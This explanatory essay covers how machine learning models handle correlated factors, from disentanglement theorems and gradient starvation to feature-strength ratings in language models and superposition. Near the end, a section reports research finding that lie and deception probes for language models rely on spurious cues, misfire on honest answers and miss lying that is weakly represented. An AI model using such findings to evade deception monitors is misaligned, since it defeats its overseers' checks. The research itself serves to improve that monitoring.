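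No method can therefore guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled examples alone. The pictures are the same whether size and redness or u₁ and u₂ generated them, so a method that finds the right factors in the first case must find the wrong ones in the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this is true even with infinite data.

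The theorem assumes that the true factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but didn't prove one. The theorem also allows any process for turning factors into pictures, but real images come from a world with more structure than that. A model may therefore still separate the factors if it has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, that suits this structure.

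If strawberries are spread evenly over a range of sizes and redness, their plot is a square, and rotating it gives a diamond. We can tell the two apart as long as the process that produces the data is linear, meaning it only adds up multiples of the factors. *Independent component analysis*, a classic method for separating mixed signals, works for linear mixtures of independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian. A nonlinear process can bend the diamond back into a square, so we can no longer use the shape to identify the factors. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) concludes that identifiability then requires extra structure. One option is to record another variable with each example, such as the time, provided the factors are independent once we know its value. Sex would not be enough for height and foot length, because they remain correlated among men and among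 women.

### When the best fit is entangled

The disentangled code fits the data at least as well as the entangled ones when the factors are independent, but it can fit worse when they are correlated. Träuble and colleagues prove this for models such as the *variational autoencoder*, which generates a picture by drawing latent variables from a fixed distribution, the *prior*, and transforming them. The prior usually makes the latent variables independent. Training changes how the model uses these variables but doesn't change the prior.

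Suppose such a model had one latent variable for how healthy a dish is and another for how vividly the menu describes it. It would choose the two independently, as if by tossing two coins, and write about 250 vivid descriptions of healthy dishes in every 1,000, whereas the data contain only 20. To match the data, the model has to use its latent variables in some other way.

Two Gaussian factors show what that other way looks like. Let c₁ and c₂ each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Dividing by the square roots gives

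u = (c₁ + c₂) / √3.8

v = (c₁ − c₂) / √0.2

u and v both have variance 1, and they are uncorrelated because the covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of c₁ minus the variance of c₂, which is zero. Since c₁ and c₂ are jointly Gaussian, u and v are therefore independent, as the prior requires. A model with this code can fit the data perfectly, but each of its latent variables mixes the two factors. Träuble and colleagues found much the same mixing in their model of size and viewing angle.

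No code with one factor per latent variable can do this. If one latent variable depended only on c₁ and the other only on c₂, they would be dependent however we stretched or squeezed each one, because c₁ and c₂ are dependent. We can get many other independent codes by rotating u and v in the same way as the strawberry axes. One of them has c₁ itself as a latent variable, together with (c₂ − 0.9c₁) / √0.19, the part of c₂ that c₁ doesn't predict. But this code is entangled too, because both latent variables change when c₁ changes and c₂ stays the same.

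We can calculate the cost of insisting on a disentangled code. In Träuble and colleagues' proof, the loss of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the true distribution of the factors and the one that the model implies. The best the model can do with independent factors is to get each factor's own distribution right and ignore the link between them. For two Gaussians, that costs

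−½ × ln(1 − r²)

per example. At r = 0.9, this is −½ × ln(0.19) = 0.83 nats, where a nat is the unit of log-probability when we use natural logarithms. Put differently, the disentangled model gives a typical training example about 2.3 times less probability than the entangled one does. The formula is also half the logarithm of the variance inflation factor, so the cost rises to about 2 nats at r = 0.99. The scarcer the off-diagonal examples, the harder it is to tell the factors apart and the more a model with a fixed independent prior gains by mixing them.

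In Locatello's theorem, disentangled and entangled codes fit the data equally well, so a slight preference for the disentangled one could be enough. Under the conditions of Träuble and colleagues' proposition, the disentangled code fits worse, and the preference would have to outweigh that loss. However, their proof is about the best possible fit, while variational autoencoders in practice maximise only a lower bound on the fit, often with extra penalties. Träuble and colleagues therefore conclude only that such methods might be biased against disentanglement, and they then tested this with 4,260 models.

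### What extra information can do

If the model can learn that its latent variables are correlated, instead of using a fixed prior, the 0.83 nats disappear. A model with c₁ and c₂ as its latent variables and a correlation of 0.9 between them then fits perfectly, but so does one with u and v and a correlation of zero, so the fit again favors neither pair.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) illustrates this with a ball on a field. We can describe the ball's position by its distances along the two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. If the model can learn any distribution for its latent variables, both descriptions fit equally well, wherever the ball tends to be. A more flexible prior therefore stops penalizing the correct description but doesn't help the model identify it.

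Labels can show this, provided that the correlation isn't perfect. They aren't enough if the training method also forces the parts of the representation to be independent. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked this out for two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. The model receives a slightly noisy measurement of each factor and has labels for both:

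| Training goal | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the two parts independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them independent given the true factors | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With labels alone, the best estimate of a factor is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the measurement of the other factor. The other factor's measurement helps because the measurements are noisy, but only as long as the factors stay correlated. Forcing the two estimates to be independent gives much worse results, because accurate estimates of correlated factors must also be correlated.

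The last row gives a weaker requirement. Among equally healthy dishes, the part of the representation that encodes health shouldn't vary with the part that encodes style. This prevents the health part from using information about style but still allows the real correlation between the two factors. Results are one percentage point worse while the correlation holds and more than three points better when it disappears.

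Even this can go wrong if the labels are too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* gives the example of a dataset where "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and some people rarely walk briskly. The label hides a correlation between the person and the kind of walk. Requiring independence within "walking" can then remove the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk, even though that difference helps distinguish walking from running. The menu table would have the same problem if most of the vivid healthy dishes were salads.

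Pairs of examples can help separate the factors even when no factor is labelled. Träuble and colleagues give the example of neighbouring video frames of a moving robot arm, in which only some factors change. Suppose that only c₁ changes between two frames, rising by 1. In the code with one factor per latent variable, a single number changes, while in the code with u and v, u rises by 0.51 and v by 2.24. A method that looks for codes in which few numbers change will therefore select the one with one factor per latent variable. But the method needs such pairs, and Träuble and colleagues point out that changing one factor at a time may be impossible for attributes such as sex and race, which matter most for fairness.

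Setting a factor directly breaks its correlation with the others. The Stanford dining hall did this for style when it served the same vegetables under different labels. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that, when everything is linear, one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough to tell the factors apart, and in the worst case that many are needed. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes.

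Data from several settings, such as different restaurants or countries, can sometimes replace deliberate interventions, but only if the settings differ in the right way. If only the correlation between c₁ and c₂ changes, say from 0.9 to 0.5, their sum and difference remain independent in both settings because the two variances are still equal, so the data still can't rule out the entangled code. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a result for Gaussian factors with linear causal links that requires sufficiently rich variation and a reference setting in which the causal influences vanish.

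Other results need weaker assumptions but recover less. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, a method can recover the whole graph of which factor causes which. But a recovered factor may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. If chefs choose a description's style based on whether the dish is healthy, we might learn that health influences style and still have a "style" variable that includes some health.

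### Dependent factors without labels

Several results from 2025 and 2026 allow the factors to be correlated without requiring labels or interventions. They replace assumptions about how often the factors occur together with assumptions about how each factor affects the data.

Simon and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine the factors, except for their order and a stretching of each scale, given two main conditions and some assumptions about smoothness. First, a small change in one factor must change the data in a direction at right angles to the effect of a small change in any other factor. Second, each factor must have a limited range, and every combination of values within those ranges must be possible, though the combinations don't have to be equally common.

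Suppose size and redness each run from 0 to 1 and every size can occur with every redness, so that together they fill a square. Their sum and difference fill a diamond instead, because not every sum can occur with every difference. When the sum is 2, for example, the difference can only be 0. This remains true however the strawberries are distributed inside the square, so even a strong correlation doesn't matter as long as it leaves no part of the square empty. In the proof, any rival code that meets the conditions has to map edges onto edges. This fixes the direction of the axes along the edges, and the smoothness assumptions extend it to the inside.

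Simon and colleagues give an example similar to the menu table, with two factors that agree 90% of the time. All the combinations occur, so the condition holds. The condition would fail if the factors always agreed, and the researchers accept that factors which never vary separately can't be identified without further supervision. The theorem also doesn't cover the two Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9, because a Gaussian is unbounded and has no edges to line up.

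They tested the theorem by training 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the right-angle condition fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty that enforced the condition greatly improved recovery, often making it close to perfect, and worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The researchers had generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often real data meet those assumptions.

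Simon and colleagues make the right angles part of the definition of a factor rather than checking for them in each dataset, which leaves open whether the factors a person cares about behave this way. For example, turning up the light and making a strawberry redder can both raise the red values of the same pixels. Their effects overlap, but most people would still call lighting and the strawberry's color separate factors.

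Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, also find exact right angles hard to justify. They instead require the factors to affect the observed features in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each factor must have a dominant influence on at least two features, raising one and lowering the other. This requires at least twice as many features as factors, which an image with thousands of pixels easily provides. Brighter light would still be a problem, because it raises pixel values and lowers none.

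A third approach considers which features each factor affects. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove several such results in *Mechanistic Independence*. In the simplest, each factor controls its own set of pixels, like the colours of a strawberry and a lemon lying side by side. The two colours could then be separable even if ripe strawberries usually appeared next to ripe lemons. Another version allows the sets to overlap, as they do with shadows and reflections, provided neither set contains the other and the model meets some further conditions. This version doesn't cover light and redness either, because the light affects every pixel that the redness does.

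None of these theorems applies directly to menu descriptions, because they assume factors that vary continuously and data that change smoothly with them. They also describe what unlimited data would determine. Simon and colleagues' theorem gives the same result whether a corner of the square holds a quarter of the examples or one in a million. In a real dataset, a strong correlation leaves the fewest examples in the off-diagonal corners, so a model may have very little evidence of where the edges are.

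## Which of two correlated factors does a model rely on?

When two factors always occur together in the training data, the data can't determine which of them a model should use, but the trained model still relies on one or both. In the simplest case, we can work out which.

Give a linear model two inputs that always have the same sign. The first is +2 or −2 and the second is +1 or −1. The model has to output +1 when both are positive and −1 when both are negative, using one weight per input:

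output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, then changes them in small steps that reduce the error. When the loss is the squared error, each step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The first input is always twice as large as the second, so w₁ always changes twice as much as w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on positive examples goes like this:

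| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output from first input | Output from second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| End | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first input ends up supplying 80% of the output and the second 20%. The ratio is 4 to 1, even though the first input is only twice as large, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and the model then multiplies that larger weight by the larger input. If the first input is positive and the second negative after training, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which has the same sign as the larger input.

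The same thing happens with the invented menu sales, where healthy dishes with plain descriptions sold six fewer portions than average. If we code both factors as +1 or −1, gradient descent from zero attributes three of the six lost portions to each factor. If we code plainness as +2 or −2 instead, it attributes 4.8 to plain wording and 1.2 to healthy food. The model then predicts that a vivid healthy dish will sell 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 portions more than average, although we changed only the units.

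For photographs and texts, which don't have units like these, the closest equivalent is how much the model's input changes when a factor changes. Park and colleagues' concept signal is based on this idea.

The 80/20 split also requires a perfect correlation. If we put the 40 exceptions back in the data, a linear model that trains for long enough reaches the same predictions whatever units we choose, though this may take a while. With both factors coded as +1 or −1, the error in the sum of the two weights shrinks 24 times as fast as the error in their difference, so if training stops early, the model will still give the two factors almost equal weight.

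### How one factor starves another

Extra layers can make the split more uneven. Suppose each input passes through two weights in a row, all starting at 0.1. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight in its chain, so growth compounds, at twice the rate for the larger input. By the time the model fits the target, the larger input supplies about 93% of the output. If the weights start at 0.01, it supplies more than 99%.

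Classifiers have a further problem, which comes from the loss they usually minimise. For two classes this is the *logistic loss*, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the *margin*: how strongly the model favours the right answer, with negative values when it favours the wrong one. The influence of an example on the next training step is proportional to

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

| Margin | Gradient factor |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
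| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

Suppose a classifier is learning to label the invented menu descriptions as healthy or indulgent, and style is the easier factor to learn. If there are no exceptions, the classifier can reach a margin of 4 from style alone. Each description then has 28 times less influence on the weights than at the start, including the weights that would have learned to recognise butter or lentils. Those weights change slowly because the classifier has little error left to learn from, not because ingredients are useless for predicting the label.

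The exceptions change this. With 960 ordinary descriptions and 40 exceptions, a classifier that uses only style reaches its lowest loss with margins of about 3.2 on the ordinary descriptions and −3.2 on the exceptions. Their gradient factors are then 0.04 and 0.96. For the style weight, the gradients from the two groups cancel out, because 960 × 0.04 = 40 × 0.96 = 38.4. For a weight that recognises healthy ingredients, they have the same sign and add up to 76.8. The exceptions are only 4% of the data but supply half of the remaining gradient for learning the harder factor. However, a large network can instead memorise the exceptions individually, which raises their margins and removes this gradient again.

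The name for this effect comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined *gradient starvation* for a slightly different case. There, every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. ("Feature" in this literature means much the same as "factor" here.)

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea further, starting with an example in which a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlap slightly, so that no straight line can separate them, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. Shifting the points just enough for a straight line to work makes the network rely on the horizontal position and ignore the vertical position. Longer training, a different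 optimizer and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

The paper also proves a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, and for two features whose learning is linked. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the network uses the weaker one. The proposed remedy is to penalise large outputs. This keeps the margins small, so examples that the network already classifies correctly using the stronger feature still have some influence on training.

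### Simple features and available features

The preference can be so strong that a model ignores the other factor entirely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping in random vehicles did not change their answers, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

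Shah and colleagues defined a feature's complexity independently of what networks learn, as the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex one may need several because the classes alternate along its range. In one test, one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, and the network relied only on the simple one.

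In another test, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature did so 100% of the time. The networks again relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Without it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. This is worse than failing to choose between two equally good explanations, because the data clearly favoured the complex features.

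Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature that such results can mix up: its *predictivity*, or how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability*, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Because relying on both of two correlated features can be the best strategy, they count reliance on a feature as bias only when it exceeds that of an ideal classifier.

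In one study's artificial data, the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When a competing feature was correct only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in scale, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In a test with pictures, the competing features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the researchers made one feature more available by enlarging its shape. ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when that colour was the less reliable clue. This may help explain why animal classifiers use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the animal does.

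Linear models showed little of this bias toward the easier feature. The two features disagreed often enough in Hermann and colleagues' data for a linear model to weight them properly. The nonlinear networks, trained on the same data, still relied more on the easier feature, so the 80/20 calculation can't fully explain the bias.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation to the correct label, so availability depends partly on the training data. A stronger correlation may therefore do harm in two ways, by leaving fewer examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label and by making the shortcut easier to learn.

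### Newer models and more data

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a small network. The network still ignored the vehicles when trained with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features. Yunis also tried training a network, finding the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and training a new network that could not use them. After enough rounds of this, the networks could use so little of the digit that they relied on the vehicle, and swapping the vehicles raised their error above 60%. On larger image networks, the method did only about as well as training several networks from different random starting points.

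More data can help, but not always. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between two costs:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits wasted per example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule about colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per training example, while a rule about shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The colour rule uses fewer bits in total until there are 3,000 examples, after which the shape rule does.

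Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into small and large numbers. They estimated the description length of each rule from how much data a network needed to learn it. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. The networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

The same trade-off can make a model less reliable as the dataset grows. In some experiments, the images contained small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only in the training environments. Using the watermarks required memorising many patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, but with more data they relied on the watermarks. So whether more data helps depends on whether the unwanted factor is simpler or more complex than the intended one.

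The type of network also affects which factor a model relies on. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, with plain networks. It used artificial features whose difficulty and reliability could vary separately. Each feature was a string of bits, and the answer depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Transformers handled unreliable features better than plain networks did, but handled long strings worse.

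In one of Paren's tests, five easy features were right 60% of the time and a hard one was always right. With 8,000 examples, both plain networks and transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the hard feature once it had ten or more bits (14 or more when the easy features had only two). Unlimited new examples helped the plain networks but often made the transformers worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of network design. But *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also argues that transformers' preference for simple functions can prevent them from learning some functions when inputs are noisy.

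Even similar language models may use different shortcuts from the same dataset, so we have to test a model to find out which correlations in the data it relies on. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never". To find out whether a classifier uses cues like this, *UNMASK* has a language model remove them without changing the relation between the sentences, then measures whether the classifier's answer changes. Of ten cues that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. For classifiers of film reviews, the same method found cues that correlated with the label but none that the models relied on.

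NC State (2025) describes research which found that models learn a spurious correlation mainly from a few of the examples that contain the spurious feature. The method developed in that research removes those examples from the training data.

### Ratings for text features

Most of these experiments compare two or three features that the researchers designed. A 2026 study of language models instead compared 37 features of ordinary text against one another, to test whether each has a *feature strength* that predicts which of any two a model will rely on.

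One comparison tested whether a model relies on language or on the presence of code. The model was trained to distinguish Spanish passages with code from English prose, then had to classify the two combinations missing from training, Spanish prose and English passages with code. It grouped Spanish prose with the Spanish code passages, so it was relying on language rather than code.

The other features included formality, passive voice, sycophancy, lying, writing in capitals, and a particular emoji. Of the 666 pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations of values. Each of these pairs had two contests, one for each way of matching the features' values, for a total of 1,326. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, covering the same topics in both groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features.

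The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, the researcher fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y. In another, the researcher kept the model fixed and trained a linear probe to separate the groups using the model's internal representations, averaged over the passage.

The result of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the two missing combinations, measured in nats. Zero is a draw, and 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. The study gives each feature a rating s so that, as closely as possible,

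result of A against B = s(A) − s(B)

This resembles Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. With invented ratings of 9 for language, 4 for code and 1 for lying, we would expect language to beat code by 5 nats, code to beat lying by 3, and language to beat lying by 8.

To test the ratings, the researcher left out one pair at a time, recalculated them from all the others and predicted the missing result:

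| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variance in the results explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

A single number per feature therefore predicts most of the outcomes. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both affect a passage from beginning to end. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

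In one test, the fine-tuned model learned to separate emotional lies from flat truths. It was then given a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The model grouped the passage with the flat truths, which matched it in tone but not in honesty, at odds of about 270 to 1.

For probes, we can explain the ratings with almost the same calculation as at the start. Let **a** be the change in the model's representation when feature A changes, and **b** the change for feature B. A simple probe for the two training groups points in the direction **a** + **b**. A passage with A but not B lies at (**a** − **b**) / 2 from the centre, so its score is

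½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²)

When the two features disagree, the probe follows the one that moves the representation further, and as before, the result depends on the squares of the two sizes. If the two changes have lengths 2 and 1 and are at right angles, a passage with only the larger-change feature scores 1.5, and a passage with both features scores 2.5. The ratio is 0.6, the same as the linear model's output when its two inputs disagreed. In the study, the size of the change predicted well how strongly probes relied on a feature.

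A feature's effect on the averaged representation predicted its strength in fine-tuning less well than its strength in probes. Small marks such as a planted random string were much stronger in fine-tuning than this effect would suggest. Strength ratings from probes and fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so the feature a probe relies on may not be the one a fine-tuned model relies on. Within each method, the ratings transferred well to four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

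The researcher repeated the contests for lying and the other safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning, while the probes changed less. Harmfulness gained a lot and became more competitive, but the others gained less and mostly stayed weak.

### Naming the feature and adding exceptions

A user who knows which feature matters can name it in the prompt. In another version of the contests, the prompt told the model to classify passages by one feature, such as how many specific figures they contained, and to ignore everything else. This made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature in most cases, including most of those where it had previously favoured the other one. At 27 billion parameters, it worked quite well even for lying. The model relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because there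 was little room for improvement. Inoculation prompting, a related technique, names an unwanted behaviour during training.

The same instruction hardly affected the probes, even though it came before the passage. Naming a feature seems to change which information the model uses for its answer but to have little effect on how it represents the text.

Making the losing feature more intense had a similar effect. When every sentence showed that feature strongly, such as by being a blatant lie, fine-tuning results moved by about 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of the close contests but not the clear ones. Probe results moved by about 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

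Exceptions helped both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The researcher also tried adding one whole off-diagonal cell to the training set, labelled by the weaker feature, and testing on the last cell. This was enough to get the last cell right for 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly in pairs that involved lying or other safety-related behaviour. So training on three of the four cells may not be enough to separate the factors if the unwanted one is much easier to learn.

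Which feature the model relies on sometimes depends on how the features are paired, which a single rating also can't explain. The model relied on mood when it learned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but on confidence when the training data paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one the model relied on. These changes happened almost only in fine-tuning, which fits the formula for probes, since flipping the sign of **b** leaves |**a**|² − |**b**|² unchanged. They usually involved features with related representations, but the researcher found no rule that predicted them.

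When two features were similar in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input and used neither feature. For these pairs, training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

AI systems did much of the work. A person designed the experiments and wrote the report, but nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the author only spot-checked the generated passages, which are the main worry. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The broad ranking is probably more reliable than any individual result because it appeared in several models and with different measures. The exact threshold of 12.7 nats deserves less confidence.

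### Probes for lies

The weakness of lying as a feature matters because researchers train probes to detect lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes whose training examples all come from situations where the model should answer truthfully. In those examples, the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes, so the probe could be detecting either one. The two differ only when the task calls for deception, and a probe for the prescribed answer would then point to the false answer.

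*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, and finds that they differ most in the composition of their training data. Some that their developers present as deception probes effectively learned from examples of lying in general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. The choice of instructions for producing the honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved the detection score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after the fact improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because someone monitoring a model may not know in advance what kind of deception to look for.

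## How are correlated factors stored inside a network?

Each layer of a network represents an example as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers often picture a factor as a *direction*, meaning a fixed pattern of changes that the network adds to these numbers when the factor is present. If several factors are present, their patterns add up. Real networks follow this picture only roughly, but it helps to show what can happen to two correlated factors.

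Suppose a layer has just two neurons. We can then plot every menu description as a point on a sheet of paper, with one neuron's activity running across and the other's running up. An indulgent, vivid description lies at (0, 0). Making the dish healthy moves the point along one arrow, and making the wording plain moves it along another. Here are three possible layouts:

| | Spread | Overlapping | Merged |
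|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow for "healthy" | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Arrow for "plain" | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Healthy, plain dish | (1.4, 0) | (1.8, 0.6) | (2, 0) |
| Healthy, vivid dish | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Indulgent, plain dish | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Indulgent, vivid dish | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the spread layout, the arrows are at right angles but run diagonally, so both neurons respond to both factors. Turning the paper by 45 degrees lines the arrows up with the axes without losing any information. Someone who inspects one neuron at a time might miss this and conclude that the network has mixed the factors up.

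In the overlapping layout, the arrows have a cosine of 0.8. An indulgent, plain dish lies 0.8 of the way along the "healthy" arrow although it isn't healthy at all. We can correct for this. If x and y are the activities of the two neurons, then

healthy = x − (4/3)y

plain = (5/3)y

The estimates are more sensitive to noise when the arrows are not at right angles. If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², each estimate here has a variance of about 2.8σ², compared with σ² for arrows of the same length at right angles. The factor of 2.8 is the variance inflation factor again, with the cosine of the angle between the arrows in place of the correlation.

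The overlap also means that the best direction for reading a factor is not the best one for changing it. To raise "healthy" without changing "plain", we have to move along (1, 0). Reading "healthy" uses the weights (1, −4/3), and a step of length 1 in that direction raises "healthy" by 1.67 but also lowers "plain" by 1.33.

In the merged layout, a vivid healthy dish and a plain indulgent one land on the same point. The two common kinds of dish remain distinct, so a network with this layout could do well on 96% of the invented menu. But no probe or edit that works from these two numbers can tell the exceptions apart. An earlier layer might still separate them, but restoring the difference in this layer would require retraining the network.

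### More features than dimensions

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent many more features than that, which researchers call *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this can work. In the simplest case, two features share a single number, which one feature makes positive and the other makes negative. A *ReLU*, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can then read each feature. The rarer the features are, the closer this readout gets to perfect, whereas any purely linear method misses at least half of each feature's variance.

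The trick fails when both features are present, because they cancel out. Rare, unrelated features seldom meet, but correlated ones often do.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied what networks do with correlated features. The researchers divided Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained, as a list of zeros and ones. A network then had to compress each list into a much shorter one and reconstruct the original. The researchers knew exactly what the features were and how often they occurred together, which they would not know for a language model.

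The network reconstructs word i as

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a fixed offset, and the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference. Earlier work mostly treated interference as noise that a network should minimise and filter out. But if words that occur together have similar directions, the interference arrives when it is useful.

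In an invented example, the output for "Christmas" gets 0.5 from its own signal, 0.3 each from "December", "snow" and "carol", and an offset of −0.8. If "Christmas" appears alone, the total is −0.3 and the ReLU returns 0. The result is 0.6 when all four words appear, and only 0.1 when the other three appear without "Christmas".

Prieto and colleagues found this pattern for the word "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but in real text the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance. In 81% of the test blocks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Using the other words in this way saves space, but it depends on the correlation. The network would probably reconstruct "Beatles" poorly in the off-diagonal examples, which are passages that mention the band without any of the usual musical vocabulary.

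The network's representations of the month names formed a circle, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. The months' directions overlapped, with no two at right angles, but they were still distinct enough for a linear decoder to recover the months with an R² of 0.98.

How much the directions overlap depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller test with 12 artificial features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had very few dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. With the Wikipedia words, related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Language models are usually trained with weight decay too, but this network only compresses lists of words, so it is a very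 simplified stand-in for a language model.

Features can overlap even when they are not correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to identify which of two American cities lies further north or west. It arranged the cities like a map, although no pair of cities appeared more than once. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, therefore distinguish two reasons features share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share them simply because the two topics rarely appear together, and we might want to separate them. The days of the week may share dimensions because the network has to represent their order, so separating them could discard useful information.

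### Neckties and moustaches

Researchers often find a factor's direction in a trained network by computing a *concept activation vector*, which points from examples without the concept to examples with it. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed these vectors for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers used the "necktie" vector to edit photographs with an image generator, the generator added moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

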